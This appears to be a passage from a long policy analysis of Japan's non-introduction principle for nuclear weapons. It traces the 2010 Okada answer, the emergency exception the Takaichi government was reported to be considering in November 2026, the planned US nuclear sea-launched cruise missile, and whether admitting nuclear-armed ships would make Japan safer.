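As long as the bombs are in American custody, they have not been transferred. The difficulty comes in wartime, when the American squadron hands a bomb to a Belgian or German pilot. The United States argues that the treaty would no longer apply once a nuclear war had begun. On that reading, the ban on transfer lapses just when a non-nuclear state would want to receive a weapon, so other members' objections are understandable.

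Russia has repeatedly accused NATO of violating both articles. Its position became harder to defend in March 2023, when President Vladimir Putin announced that he would place tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus and train Belarusian crews. He pointed out that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades, and claimed that Russia would not be breaking its obligations. This contradicts Russia's accusation that the practice is illegal in NATO countries such as Belgium.

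Japan would have had a weaker case for nuclear sharing than NATO's members. The treaty's text makes no exception for arrangements that existed in the 1960s, so if NATO reads it correctly, Japan could rely on the same reading. But Japan could not use the historical defence, because Washington and Moscow were settling a European problem and Japan would be starting something new in Asia. China had no part in that bargain, and it clashed with Western states over nuclear sharing at the treaty's review conference in August 2022, one of the disputes covered in *ウクライナ戦争と NPT再検討会議* (浅田, 2023). Kishida was the first Japanese prime minister to attend the conference in person, and he went to promote disarmament. A request for American bombs would have badly damaged his standing there.

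A sharing agreement for Japan would also have made it difficult for a South Korean government to explain why South Korea should not have one. In a poll published in February 2022, 56 per cent of South Koreans supported having American nuclear weapons in their country, and 71 per cent supported building their own.

### What Japan obtained instead

Japan's main channel for discussing American nuclear policy is the Extended Deterrence Dialogue, which it has held regularly with the United States since 2010. Diplomats and defence officials from both countries use it to discuss threats, forces and how they would act together in a crisis. The United States also consulted Japan informally while preparing its reviews of nuclear policy. In its new defence strategy of December 2022, Kishida's government promised to deepen the talks on extended deterrence.

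South Korea got a more prominent version in April 2023, when President Yoon Suk-yeol and President Biden signed the Washington Declaration. It was the first presidential-level document devoted solely to extended deterrence for South Korea, and it set up a Nuclear Consultative Group for the two countries. The submarine visit to Busan followed within months. Although many South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons in the country permanently, their government accepted consultation and visits instead.

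In July 2024 Japanese and American foreign and defence ministers held their first separate meeting on extended deterrence, which they had mostly left to officials. On 27 December 2024 the two governments announced that they had completed Guidelines for Extended Deterrence, but they did not publish the text. According to their short announcement, the guidelines strengthen existing procedures for consultation and communication. They also cover the messages the allies send to deter an enemy and how Japan's forces can support American deterrence.

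This gives Japan some of what NATO members get from the Nuclear Planning Group, without hosting American bombs or providing pilots to deliver them. It may also reduce the uncertainty the Stimson Center found among Japanese officials about what would trigger an American response, because officials who have rehearsed a crisis together should have a better idea of what each other's governments would do. Japan still can neither veto nor order American use of nuclear weapons. In an emergency, it would depend on the American president to follow the agreed procedure and listen to Japan's views.

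The guidelines did not require Japan to change any of its three principles. They also left open what would happen if, in such an emergency, the United States asked to bring a nuclear-armed ship into a Japanese port.

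## The non-introduction principle and the proposed emergency exception

In March 2010, Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said that the government of the day would decide in an emergency whether to admit a nuclear-armed American ship. Later cabinets used this as their standard reply. In November 2026, Japanese news organisations reported a proposed emergency exception that would put the substance of his answer into the three security documents, alongside the three non-nuclear principles.

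### What Okada said in March 2010

On 9 March 2010 an inquiry that Okada had ordered confirmed the secret 1960 record on port calls. According to Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's daily, American forces probably brought nuclear weapons into Japan routinely until at least the 1980s. Okada therefore had to explain what the non-introduction principle would now mean. On 17 March he told the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee that Japan would keep all three principles, but he described a situation in which it might have to admit a nuclear-armed ship.

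Okada said that if, in an emergency, Japan could not protect its security without allowing a temporary port call by ships carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would stake its own fate on a decision and explain it to the public. The anti-nuclear campaigner Akira Kawasaki reproduces the Japanese text of this statement in his newsletter.

Okada's phrase *seiken no meiun* refers to the fate of the government itself, but translators have often altered it. Yamamoto's *Involving three non-nuclear principles, Kishida administration carries on past DPJ stance* describes the government as making "a fateful decision", and the Taiwanese news site Newtalk describes it as deciding the fate of Japan. Okada apparently meant that a cabinet that allowed nuclear weapons into Japan should be ready to lose office over it. His answer mentions no other penalty for a bad decision.

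Okada's conditions are strict. He was talking about a temporary visit by a ship, which excludes weapons stored ashore, and the visit has to be necessary for Japan's security, not just useful. Suppose the United States wanted to send a nuclear-armed submarine to Yokosuka for three days to show its support for Japan, as it sent one to Busan in 2023. The visit might reassure the Japanese public and worry Beijing, but a prime minister would struggle to argue that Japan could not be defended without it. A damaged submarine that could reach no other port would be a somewhat better case, though the danger would be mainly to the crew.

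Okada left a good deal open:

- He did not define an emergency. Japanese law has categories for this, such as an armed attack on Japan, or an attack on a close partner that threatens Japan's own survival. It generally requires the Diet's approval before Japanese forces fight in either case. Okada used none of these terms and gave the Diet no part in the decision.
- He did not say whether the government would explain itself before the ship arrived or after it had left.
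- He did not say how Japan would learn that a ship was carrying nuclear weapons, given that the United States neither confirms nor denies it.

The last gap also makes the decision hard to explain to voters. A prime minister can't tell them why a nuclear-armed ship is in port unless the US government lets her say that it is nuclear-armed.

Okada also did not promise that Japan would agree to a visit. In November 2026, Nagasaki Culture Telecasting, a local broadcaster, described his answer as a statement that Japan would allow nuclear weapons in under exceptional circumstances. That overstates his answer, because a government that follows it can still refuse.

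### How later cabinets adopted it

Okada belonged to the Democratic Party of Japan, which lost power to the LDP in 2012, but the LDP's cabinets kept his answer. Fumio Kishida confirmed it on 7 March 2022, during the argument over nuclear sharing. Hiroyuki Konishi of the Constitutional Democratic Party had asked him in the upper house's budget committee how sharing could fit with the three non-nuclear principles.

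Kishida again ruled out nuclear sharing. But at the same session, Yamamoto reported, he cited Okada's statement and said that his administration was "carrying on the stance", which left open the possibility of a port call by a nuclear-armed ship.

This drew far less attention than the prime minister's rejection of nuclear sharing, probably because the position was twelve years old and had come from a rival party. Konishi's party had grown out of Okada's, so it could hardly accuse the prime minister of betraying the principles for quoting its own former foreign minister.

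The Okada answer has modest official status. A minister gave it orally in committee, and successive governments have maintained it by having ministers repeat it. It does not appear in the 2022 National Security Strategy, so a reader of that document would not know that the policy had an exception.

### Takaichi's objection to the 2022 wording

The official English translation of the 2022 strategy says that Japan will "adhere" to a basic policy of observing the three non-nuclear principles. The Japanese sentence differs slightly, declaring that the basic policy of firmly maintaining (*kenji*) the principles will not change in future.

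Takaichi was minister for economic security in Kishida's cabinet when the government drafted it. In a 2024 book she wrote that she had asked for the word *kenji* to be removed, according to a mid-November 2026 Sankei Shimbun report relayed by Newtalk. (English reports usually translate *kenji* as "adhere", although the official translation uses "observing" there.) She also wrote that not permitting introduction was unrealistic. Shimbun Akahata, which opposes her, gives a harsher account, saying that she called the principle a hindrance to the Japan-US alliance in one of her books.

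Her request failed. She had little chance, because the prime minister came from Hiroshima and Komeito, his coalition partner, strongly supported the principles. But she had found an inconsistency. In March 2022 the cabinet confirmed that it might let in a nuclear-armed ship in an emergency, yet in December it declared in the strategy, without qualification, that its policy of upholding the principles would not change. To be consistent, the government had to add an exception to the strategy or drop the Okada answer. Takaichi favoured loosening the strategy.

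### From November 2025 to October 2026

Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025, after Komeito left the coalition and Ishin agreed to replace it. The new partners agreed to revise the three security documents, which the government had not expected to revise until about 2027, according to the Sekai Nippo, a conservative daily.

On 11 November 2025 an opposition member asked Takaichi in the lower house's budget committee whether the new documents would keep the pledge. She replied that it was too early to say how they would be worded. Later that month she said her government was upholding the three principles as a matter of policy and that she had not ordered a review.

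She has used roughly the same formula ever since. Saying that the government *is upholding* the principles doesn't commit it to keeping them in its next strategy, whereas the 2022 text included a commitment about the future. She has usually added that her government follows the Okada answer, and Kawasaki notes that she has also rejected both a Japanese bomb and nuclear sharing. That left port calls as the part of the policy most likely to change.

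On 18 December 2025, Japanese media reported that an official in the prime minister's office had told journalists off the record that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The official presented this as a personal opinion and did not expect Japan to acquire them soon. The next day, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said that the government was upholding the three non-nuclear principles.

The remark is weaker evidence about policy than the attention it drew might suggest. It concerned possession, which the NPT and the Atomic Energy Basic Act forbid, and nobody in the government proposed changing either. The government's replies are still informative, because it disowned the idea of possession within a day but declined for most of the following year to say whether the next strategy would keep the non-introduction principle in full.

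Takaichi became a little more specific on 14 October 2026, when Shinichi Isa, an opposition member with a Komeito background, questioned her in the lower house's budget committee. She repeated that her government was upholding the principles, but said there was "still room for discussion" about how the documents would express them. The translation is from Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report. Nikkei took her to mean that she might change the wording without changing the principles themselves.

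In Shimbun Akahata's fuller quotation, she says that the treatment of the Okada answer is also open to consideration. This might involve referring to the answer in the new documents. Kawasaki reports that Nikkei had by then also learned that the government and the ruling parties were considering such a reference.

Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi was more cautious. He told the lower house's security committee the same month that the government should think carefully about what would change if it put the Okada answer into the documents, including how others would see it.

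### What the ruling parties and the defence minister asked for

Both governing parties submitted proposals for the revision in June 2026. Ishin handed the prime minister a paper titled as a national security strategy for an age of "thirty years of crisis". In it, the party called for a realistic examination of the non-introduction principle and, according to Sankei, for Japan to start considering nuclear sharing. Ishin had also demanded a review in 2022 but quickly dropped the demand.

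Kawasaki points out that the LDP's paper did not mention the three non-nuclear principles. The party may have been avoiding an argument among its members, or leaving Takaichi free to choose. When reports of an exception appeared five months later, the LDP, the larger governing party, had asked the government neither to make one nor to keep the principles.

From July, Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi repeatedly called for discussion of nuclear policy "without taboo". Abe had used much the same language in 2022, but he was out of office by then. On 30 November, Koizumi told Sankei that Japan needed a realistic debate about revising the ban on introduction, according to a summary on the news aggregator Headtopics. He does not seem to have proposed any wording of his own.

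### The expert panel

Takaichi's government also set up a panel of outside experts, chaired by Kenichiro Sasae, a former ambassador to Washington. The panel began work in April 2026, and its second meeting, on 8 June, dealt with diplomacy and defence. Koji Yamazaki, formerly Japan's most senior military officer, called for a review of the non-introduction principle. He argued that nuclear threats were becoming more real and that Japan had to decide how to handle nuclear deterrence.

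Few of the others agreed with him. According to the secretariat's account, reported by Jiji Press, one member saw room for a review if the United States said it was necessary, and three urged caution. Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, accepted that nuclear deterrence was important but said that any change to the principles would deserve its own expert panel. She told reporters that most members opposed tying the question to the three documents.

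The cautious members objected mostly to the procedure. According to the secretariat, no one at the meeting expressly said that Japan should uphold the principles, so a slower process might have persuaded some of these members.

The one member who sided with Yamazaki also set a different condition from Okada's. Under the Okada answer, the Japanese government judges whether Japan can be defended without the port call. If a US request is enough, the United States largely makes that judgement, though Japan could still refuse.

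On 24 November the panel was preparing to recommend that Japan "continue to maintain" the principles, according to a report on Headtopics that does not name its original publisher. The notes to the panel's draft recorded that some members wanted a flexible response to changing conditions. The notes also included an argument for revising non-introduction to make deterrence more effective. Other members thought the discussion of deterrence should stay separate from the principles.

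Jiji Press' *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, published on 26 November, reported that the draft called on Japan to maintain the "basic philosophy" of the three principles. A government could keep that philosophy and still allow an exception to one of the rules based on it. The reported draft neither recommended nor ruled out an exception, and it left the choice to the government and the ruling parties.

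### The reports of November 2026

Kyodo News first reported the plan on 5 November, according to the Hong Kong site HK01. The government was considering a passage in the National Security Strategy that would allow nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, while leaving the three principles unchanged. Officials hoped a written statement would strengthen American extended deterrence more than answers in the Diet alone could. Kyodo added that the government still had to settle the criteria for a decision, the procedure between Japan and the United States, and how to report to the Diet.

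Kyodo's sources also saw the exception as a possible compromise between Ishin, which wanted to change the principle, and the LDP, much of which was wary. It would let Ishin say that the policy had changed and the LDP say that the principles were intact.

Jiji Press ran a similar story five days later, on the day the two parties held working-level talks on the revision. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) cited informed sources who said the government was leaning towards including the substance of Okada's remarks "in some form". The government would decide after the party talks and the panel's discussions.

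On 11 November the Asahi Shimbun described the exception more narrowly, according to Oh Young-sang's *日 비핵 3원칙 흔들리나...'핵 반입 금지' 예외 명문화 검토* for the South Korean agency Newspim. In Asahi's version, the government would allow a port call by a nuclear-armed American ship if it judged that Japan would be hard to defend otherwise. Sankei also wrote of temporary port calls, while Kyodo and Jiji wrote more generally of nuclear weapons entering Japan.

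This difference could be important. An exception for port calls would cover a submarine at Yokosuka or Sasebo. An exception for bringing in nuclear weapons could also cover a nuclear-armed bomber at an airfield, or missiles on land for as long as the emergency lasted. The reporters may have been summarising the same plan in different words, since all of them traced it to the Okada answer. But no one had published a text, and what the exception allowed would depend on its wording.

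Some officials seem to have cared as much about whose words the strategy used. Nagasaki Culture Telecasting reported on 12 November that one senior official had asked how long the government would go on calling it "the Okada answer", and wanted Takaichi's government to have its own wording. Another told Sankei that it would be better to put the statement in the documents than to keep quoting Okada. New wording would let the government loosen Okada's conditions without saying so, especially the condition that Japan cannot be defended any other way.

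According to HK01, Kyodo reported on 20 November that the government's draft kept the principles and added the exception. The draft dealt separately with whether Japan should acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which concerns propulsion rather than weapons.

LDP members disagreed about the exception and had not settled on a party line by 1 December. At a meeting of the party's security research commission on 11 November, some members went further and asked for a study of nuclear sharing, according to a Kyodo report relayed by Sputnik. Sankei reported that many of the party's defence specialists thought the exception would make almost no practical difference. Keitaro Ohno, a senior member of the commission, told the public broadcaster NHK on 22 November that writing in the exception was one option, according to a Kyodo report relayed by Red Star News of China. When the commission met again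 on 1 December, several members were cautious about the exception, according to a TV Asahi report relayed by China News Service.

### Comparing the three texts

| | 2022 strategy | Okada answer, 2010 | Emergency exception, as reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main statement | The policy of upholding the three principles will not change | In a dire enough emergency, the government of the day decides | The principles remain, with an exception for emergencies |
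| What could come in | No nuclear weapons | Weapons aboard a ship on a temporary port call | Reports differ: port calls only, or nuclear weapons in general |
| Condition | No exception | Japan cannot protect its security otherwise | An emergency; criteria unsettled |
| Who decides | Not applicable | The Japanese government of the day | Probably the same; procedure with the United States unsettled |
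| Public accountability | Not applicable | The government explains its decision and stakes its survival on it | Procedure for reporting to the Diet unsettled |
| Official form | Cabinet-approved document | Minister's reply in a Diet committee | Cabinet-approved document, if adopted |

The exception would change very little in law, because the non-introduction principle is not based on a treaty or statute. The 1971 Diet resolution would remain in place. It does not mention emergencies, so opponents could object, on political but not legal grounds, that the new strategy departs from it.

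The main formal effect of writing the exception into the National Security Strategy would be to make it harder to withdraw. As things stand, a future government could abandon the Okada answer by having a minister tell the Diet that it no longer applied. If the exception were in the Strategy, that government would need a new cabinet decision to remove it and would have to explain the removal to Washington. The principle itself would have no more legal protection than before.

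The practical effect depends on how much detail the government adds. A prime minister who follows the Okada answer can already admit a nuclear-armed ship. If the new text only repeats that answer, she will have no more guidance in a crisis than she has now. If it sets criteria and a procedure, officials can work out in advance who receives an American request, which ministers decide, what to tell the prefectural governor and when to report to the Diet. The Guidelines for Extended Deterrence of December 2024 may already cover some of this, but they are secret.

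A joint procedure would also force the two governments to deal with a disagreement they have avoided since 1960. The exception covers how Japan would answer a request, but under the American reading the United States does not need to make one before a port call. For the procedure to work, the United States would have to agree to ask, at least in emergencies, and so tell Japan which ships were carrying nuclear weapons. The November reports do not show that it had agreed to this.

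The change in what Japan signals to other countries would be much easier to see. Since 2022, Japan has told allies and adversaries in its most important security document that its policy of upholding the principles will not change. In the new document, it would tell them that it might admit American nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Foreign governments could already learn this from the Diet record, but a passage approved by the whole cabinet would be more prominent and more deliberate.

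Japanese officials disagreed about whether that was desirable. Kyodo's sources expected it to strengthen deterrence, although they also worried that China would step up its accusations of "new militarism". A Foreign Ministry official told Sankei that the risks outweighed the benefits, given how other countries would react. Both views depend on foreign governments taking the new wording seriously even if Japan's freedom of action stayed the same.

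### The preamble to the arms-transfer rules

Japan's rules on arms exports also mention the three non-nuclear principles, and the government considered removing the reference. The Government of Japan's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2014), a separate policy despite its similar name, sets conditions for selling or giving military equipment to other countries. Its preamble lists the policies that Japan "has adhered to" since the war: keeping an exclusively defensive posture, not becoming a military power that threatens others, and observing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles.

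Kyodo reported on 17 November 2026 that the government planned to delete the nuclear reference from the arms-transfer rules because it had no direct connection with arms exports. Newtalk, which relayed the report, wrongly placed the deletion in the three security documents, separate texts that the government planned to revise in parallel. Kyodo also expected the government to replace the phrase about not becoming a threatening military power with a reference to Japan's basic idea of itself as a peaceful nation, and to keep the commitment to a defensive posture.

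A week later, Asahi reported a different explanation, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). A government source told the newspaper that the preamble dated from the coalition with Komeito, which was cautious about arms exports, and that it "no longer aligns" with the current push to expand them.

The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a nuclear reference that has no connection with arms exports can't obstruct them. The government's record also counts against the second explanation, since the sentence on the non-nuclear principles did not prevent the largest relaxation of the same rules so far. On 21 April 2026, six months after Komeito had left the coalition, the government amended the rules to allow exports of lethal weapons in principle while keeping the sentence.

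A former LDP minister made a similar point to The Japan Times, according to UA.News. The former minister said that the reference had never obstructed exports and that the reaction to its removal at home and abroad might do more harm than good. Other sources in the ruling party feared that people would think the government was taking the principles lightly.

The deletion would have no legal effect on nuclear policy, because the preamble describes what Japan has done and the rules that follow concern only who may receive equipment and on what terms. But the deletion would remove one of the places where the cabinet has affirmed the principles without qualification. If the government also added the exception to the National Security Strategy, neither document would contain the pledge as it stood in April 2026.

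### What was still undecided in early December

Jiji expected the panel to hold its last meeting as early as 7 December and then report to Takaichi. The government aimed to have the cabinet approve the new security documents in mid-to-late December. As of early December, the panel had not submitted its report, and the cabinet had not decided on the exception or the preamble. The government could still limit the exception to port calls, write it more broadly, or leave the Okada answer in the Diet record.

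The timetable left the Diet very little time to examine any of this. Kawasaki noted that the session was due to end on 12 December, five days after the earliest date for the panel's final meeting. Unless the Diet extended the session, the cabinet would probably settle the wording after it ended.

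## Would admitting nuclear-armed ships make Japan safer?

For now, the emergency exception would do little for Japan's safety. The only American vessels that carry nuclear weapons are ballistic-missile submarines, which are safest and most useful at sea. This may change in the 2030s, when the US Navy plans to put nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines of a type that often visits Japanese ports. But most of those visits would be routine, so the emergency exception would not cover them.

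Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former assistant chief cabinet secretary, is a prominent advocate of letting the ships in. He supported nuclear sharing in 2022. In Jiji Press' *Nuke-Armed Ship’s Call on Japan to Help Deter China* (2026), he argued that Japan should abolish the non-introduction principle or replace it with a promise not to let an adversary attack Japan with nuclear weapons. The government's plan is more modest, but its supporters rely on much the same reasoning:

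1. China and North Korea have expanded their nuclear forces so much that Japan needs stronger American deterrence.
2. That deterrence works only if nuclear-armed American forces can move freely, including into Japanese ports.
3. The non-introduction principle could stop them in a crisis.
4. A visible port call would make an attack on Japan less likely.
5. A written exception would add something to the Okada answer.

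### How the threat has changed

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025, up from about 350 four years earlier. It estimated that North Korea had about 50 and enough material for up to 40 more. The US military stockpile was about 3,700. China and North Korea have probably added to their totals since. Sankei reported in November 2026, according to Newtalk, that China planned to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The US Defense Department has projected the same number, but Beijing has not announced a target.

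China is also building more weapons suited to a regional war. Kadlec (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear deterrence policy, told a congressional subcommittee in *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* that China was investing heavily in regional missiles and other systems that can deliver either nuclear or conventional weapons. He warned that China might use its growing forces to keep the United States out of a conflict, and said North Korean missiles could already strike Japan with either kind of warhead. He had a reason to stress the danger because he was asking Congress to pay for new American weapons, but independent estimates also show both arsenals growing.

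Suppose China threatened to use one small nuclear weapon against an American base in Japan unless US forces stayed away from Taiwan. A president who defied the threat would have to consider what China might do to American cities if the war escalated. Rajagopalan (2025) argues in *Japan edges towards hosting nuclear weapons* that if China reached nuclear parity with the United States, Tokyo would have to worry that Washington's commitment might falter.

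Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi has also pointed to Europe, where Finland lifted its ban in June 2026 on bringing in, transporting and storing nuclear weapons. Nicole Sukiasyants, a Japan specialist interviewed by the Russian exile news site The Insider, thought Japanese politicians were using Europe mainly as a public argument and that China and Taiwan were driving the change.

The threat has grown, but that doesn't mean Japan should allow port calls by nuclear-armed ships. A nuclear-armed submarine in Yokosuka would neither reduce the number of Chinese warheads nor protect American cities from them.

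### What American ships carry today

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, submarines and naval aircraft. The Navy withdrew its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles by mid-1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). The Navy ended the nuclear role of surface ships but kept the option of returning the missiles to attack submarines. The Obama administration judged the missiles redundant in 2010, and the Navy had retired them by 2013. Kuramitsu's *Revisiting Japan’s Non-Nuclear Principles* (2026) notes that Japan was among the Asian allies worried about losing them completely.

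| US vessels | Nuclear weapons aboard now | Plans | Calls at Japanese ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic-missile submarines | Trident missiles, some with low-yield warheads | The Columbia class will replace the Ohio class | Not normally |
| Attack submarines | None since 1992 | A new nuclear cruise missile for the Virginia class | Often |
| Aircraft carriers and other surface ships | None since 1992 | The same missile on a proposed battleship | Often; one carrier has its home port at Yokosuka |

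Kanehara accepts that Japan does not currently need to worry about American nuclear weapons entering the country. Jiji recalled in August 2026 that Takaichi, before taking office, often asked whether Japan would refuse a nuclear-armed American ship even when its people were in danger. Until the new missile arrives, her question applies only to ballistic-missile submarines, and the United States has little military reason to send one.

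### The new cruise missile

Donald Trump's first administration proposed the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile, or SLCM-N, in 2018. Joe Biden's administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and in 2023 passed a law requiring an initial capability by September 2034. Congress later wanted a limited deployment by September 2032, according to an Asahi report relayed by the South Korean agency Yonhap. Kadlec promised a limited capability in the early 2030s, and Kanehara expects the missile in the second half of the decade.

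The programme officially began in December 2025, and work on prototypes has only just started. *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes* (Naval Today, 2026) reports that the Navy awarded five agreements on 23 September 2026, three for the missile and two for its canisters. The companies should finish that work by the end of 2027. One of them, Raytheon, announced in November that it was moving from early concepts to development in preparation for prototype demonstrations. *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile* (Satam, 2026) reports that the Navy plans to put the missile on Virginia-class submarines and the proposed Trump-class battleship.

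Funding for the missile is less certain than political support for it. Salem (2026), in *Williams*, reported that the White House left the missile out of its budget request for fiscal 2027, although the head of the US nuclear weapons agency expected it to be in the next one. Even 2032 therefore looks optimistic.

The missile's supporters argue that it would let an attack submarine stay near China unseen with a low-yield nuclear weapon. Bombers, they say, need time to fly from the United States, and an enemy could destroy aircraft at regional bases before they took off. Biden's officials replied that the United States already had low-yield warheads on Trident missiles, as well as bombs and missiles for aircraft. They also warned that nuclear missiles would leave less room for conventional ones. That could hurt Japan in a war over Taiwan, where attack submarines might need their conventional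 weapons from the first day.

### Whether American forces need Japanese ports

Kanehara argues that American strategic nuclear weapons are too destructive to use, so Japan should ask whether the United States would defend it with tactical ones. He also claims that deterrence will not work unless American ships carrying nuclear weapons can enter Japanese ports.

In his first point, he understates what the United States already has, since it announced in 2020 that it had deployed low-yield warheads on Trident missiles. He could reply that China would not know whether an approaching Trident carried one small warhead or several large ones, and might assume the worst. This is a good argument for a cruise missile, but it does not show that vessels carrying the missile need to enter Japan. The old nuclear Tomahawk had a range of 2,500 kilometres. If the new missile has a similar range, a submarine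 in the Philippine Sea could strike the Chinese coast without going near a Japanese port.

American officials have promoted the missile partly on these grounds. Kadlec told Congress it would provide a regional nuclear presence "without dependence on allied host nations". If he is right, the missile's deterrent effect doesn't depend on Japan letting the ships that carry it dock.

Submarines need ports for repairs and supplies, though. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that opposes the missile, lists Japan's ban among the missile's disadvantages because the ban could complicate resupply. If a nuclear-armed submarine could not use Yokosuka, it might have to go to Guam, about 2,500 kilometres away, a trip of nearly three days each way at 20 knots. The Navy would lose patrol time, but the missile would still deter while the submarine was at sea.

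According to Kyodo, the emergency exception Takaichi called for in March 2022 was for passage through Japanese waters, not access to ports. But Japan claims only three nautical miles of territorial sea in five important straits, instead of the usual twelve, so submarines can travel between the Pacific and the Sea of Japan without entering Japanese waters.

The principle is also less of an obstacle in a crisis than its critics suggest, because the Okada answer already lets the cabinet admit a ship. It is more likely to cause trouble beforehand, because American planners have little reason to include a Japanese port in a nuclear plan if they won't know until a crisis whether they can use it. Kanehara complains that the Okada answer is "not enough" because it does not settle who would decide. Okada did say that the government of the day would decide, but he didn't say which ministers, or how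 quickly they should act.

It is unclear how much this bothers Washington. Kuramitsu finds former officials in both countries who favour a review, but a UPI report excerpted in Slashdot's *Prime Minister Leaves Door Open For Reviewing Policy of No Nuclear Weapons* notes that the United States had not publicly demanded a change. It may have asked in private, but if not, Japan would be removing an obstacle its ally has not complained about.

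### What a missile submarine gains from entering port

A ballistic-missile submarine would gain almost nothing militarily from docking in Japan. It can already strike China or North Korea from the open sea, where Kadlec considers such submarines the most survivable part of the American nuclear force. A satellite could photograph the submarine in port, and a missile could hit it there. A Chinese submarine could also wait outside the harbour and try to follow it when it left. China is now better able to do this. An American submarine commander quoted in The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026) warned that China had commissioned eight nuclear-powered attack submarines of an improved type in less than four years.

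Any benefit would therefore come from people seeing the submarine. A visit might show Beijing that the Japanese government was willing to take a political risk and that the two allies were working closely together. But there is little evidence that such visits deter anyone. North Korea fired two short-range ballistic missiles the day after USS *Kentucky* arrived in Busan in July 2023. The launch doesn't prove the visit failed, since the visit was meant to discourage a much more serious attack, but it doesn't support Kanehara's claim either.

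A port call is also temporary. If the submarine left while the crisis was worsening, Chinese leaders might think the allies were backing down. If it stayed, the allies would be keeping one of their most valuable weapons where China could most easily destroy it.

Atsuko Higashino, the University of Tsukuba professor who sat on Takaichi's expert panel, disputes that opening the ports would produce any deterrence. In Jiji Press' *Deterrence Can Be Enhanced without Nonnuclear Rule Change* (2026), she said that allowing nuclear weapons in would not mean that they arrived, or that Japan would be safer if they did. She would instead strengthen conventional forces, military facilities, roads and ports, so that an enemy could see that an attack would do little lasting damage. She also expects any crisis to involve cyberattacks and attempts to manipulate public opinion, which nuclear weapons would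 do little to prevent.

Stronger ports and runways would help Japan against the attacks she considers likely. They would help less if China used a nuclear threat to keep the United States out of a war, which is the danger Kanehara has in mind. In that case Japan would depend on the American president to stand firm, whether or not a submarine was in port.

### Asking for consent without knowing what is aboard

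The Okada answer leaves Japan to decide whether to admit a ship, while the United States will neither confirm nor deny that the ship carries nuclear weapons. This U.S. policy hides little about a ballistic-missile submarine, because everyone assumes that it carries nuclear missiles. If Washington asked to bring one into Yokosuka, Japanese ministers would know that agreeing meant admitting nuclear weapons.

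Attack submarines are harder to deal with. The government can now say that they bring in no nuclear weapons, because the US Navy stopped deploying such weapons on them in the 1990s. Kanehara thinks that even this "can be called a 'lie'", given the American policy of silence. He goes too far, because the withdrawal is public knowledge and gives the government good grounds for its claim. But once some Virginia-class submarines carry nuclear missiles, the government will lose those grounds for every visit by a submarine of that class.

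The security scholar Michito Tsuruoka raised this issue in Taiwan's Liberty Times in May 2026. The Okada answer covers a temporary port call in an emergency, but a Virginia-class submarine might come to collect supplies when there is no emergency. The United States would probably not reveal whether it had nuclear weapons aboard, and its reading of "introduction" would not require it to consult Japan. Tsuruoka concludes that if Japan believes such visits strengthen deterrence, it should openly accept them in peacetime. Kanehara similarly wants the government to admit American ships even when it doesn't know what they carry.

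A written emergency exception could make this problem worse. If the strategy admits nuclear-armed ships only during an emergency, it implies that they may not enter at other times. The government would then have to assume that every routine visitor carried no nuclear weapons, or ask Washington, which does not want to answer. New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* in 1985 because the United States would not say whether it was nuclear-armed, and the next year Washington suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand.

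Kuramitsu sets out other choices. Japan could adopt the American definition of "introduction", which would settle the question of routine visits but mean abandoning its own long-standing one. It could also refuse all ships that might carry the missile, as survivors' groups would prefer, but that would risk a serious dispute with the United States.

The United States may change its own policy first. *Deterrence Dynamics and Operational Requirements* (Wirtz 2025), a report for the US Navy, finds that the new missile challenges the policy of neither confirming nor denying, and recommends that the Navy update its public statements. Japan could consent more easily if this led the United States to tell it privately which vessels carry nuclear weapons. Even then, Japan might struggle to keep that information secret for long, because outside analysts now have satellite images good enough to raise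 awkward questions about which submarines are in port.

### Doubts inside the government

Supporters of the written exception think it would show more commitment than a minister's answer in the Diet, according to a Mainichi report relayed by the Russian magazine Profil. This could matter if American officials doubted that a future cabinet would honour the minister's answer, but every government since 2010 has accepted that answer.

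Many officials and LDP politicians are unconvinced. Some in the government told Jiji Press in January 2026 that Japan did not need a review because it already had "2.5" non-nuclear principles. A former LDP minister wondered whether the debate had any point. A senior official at the Defence Ministry, which would have to work with the new rule, told Sankei that no review was necessary as long as the United States neither confirmed nor denied what its ships carried. The official had a point about current operations, because Japan can avoid a decision by not asking, but that will be harder once the new missile is in service.

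Kanehara himself warns that the prime minister will fail if she seems to be forcing a change on a divided country. He wants an expert panel to debate the question openly, and a revision only if most of the public supports it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, makes a stronger argument for starting early. In a discussion of nuclear sharing and introduction, it says that preparations would take many years. If so, secret planning with the United States would help more than a sentence in the strategy, and the December 2024 guidelines already give the two governments a framework for that planning.

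### Reactions in China, Russia and South Korea

Chinese officials objected long before anyone reported a draft. On 14 November 2025 the Foreign Ministry said it was "seriously concerned" about Japan's military moves and accused Takaichi of hinting that Japan might abandon the principles. In January 2026 its spokeswoman Mao Ning called the talk of revision part of a grave challenge to the non-proliferation regime, according to Bloomberg's *China widens attack on Japan's nuclear ambitions as relations worsen* (2026). In late September another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Japan of seeking to have nuclear weapons deployed on its territory. He added that Japan could not choose to "allow discussion" of possessing them, according to *China urges Japan to abide by Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

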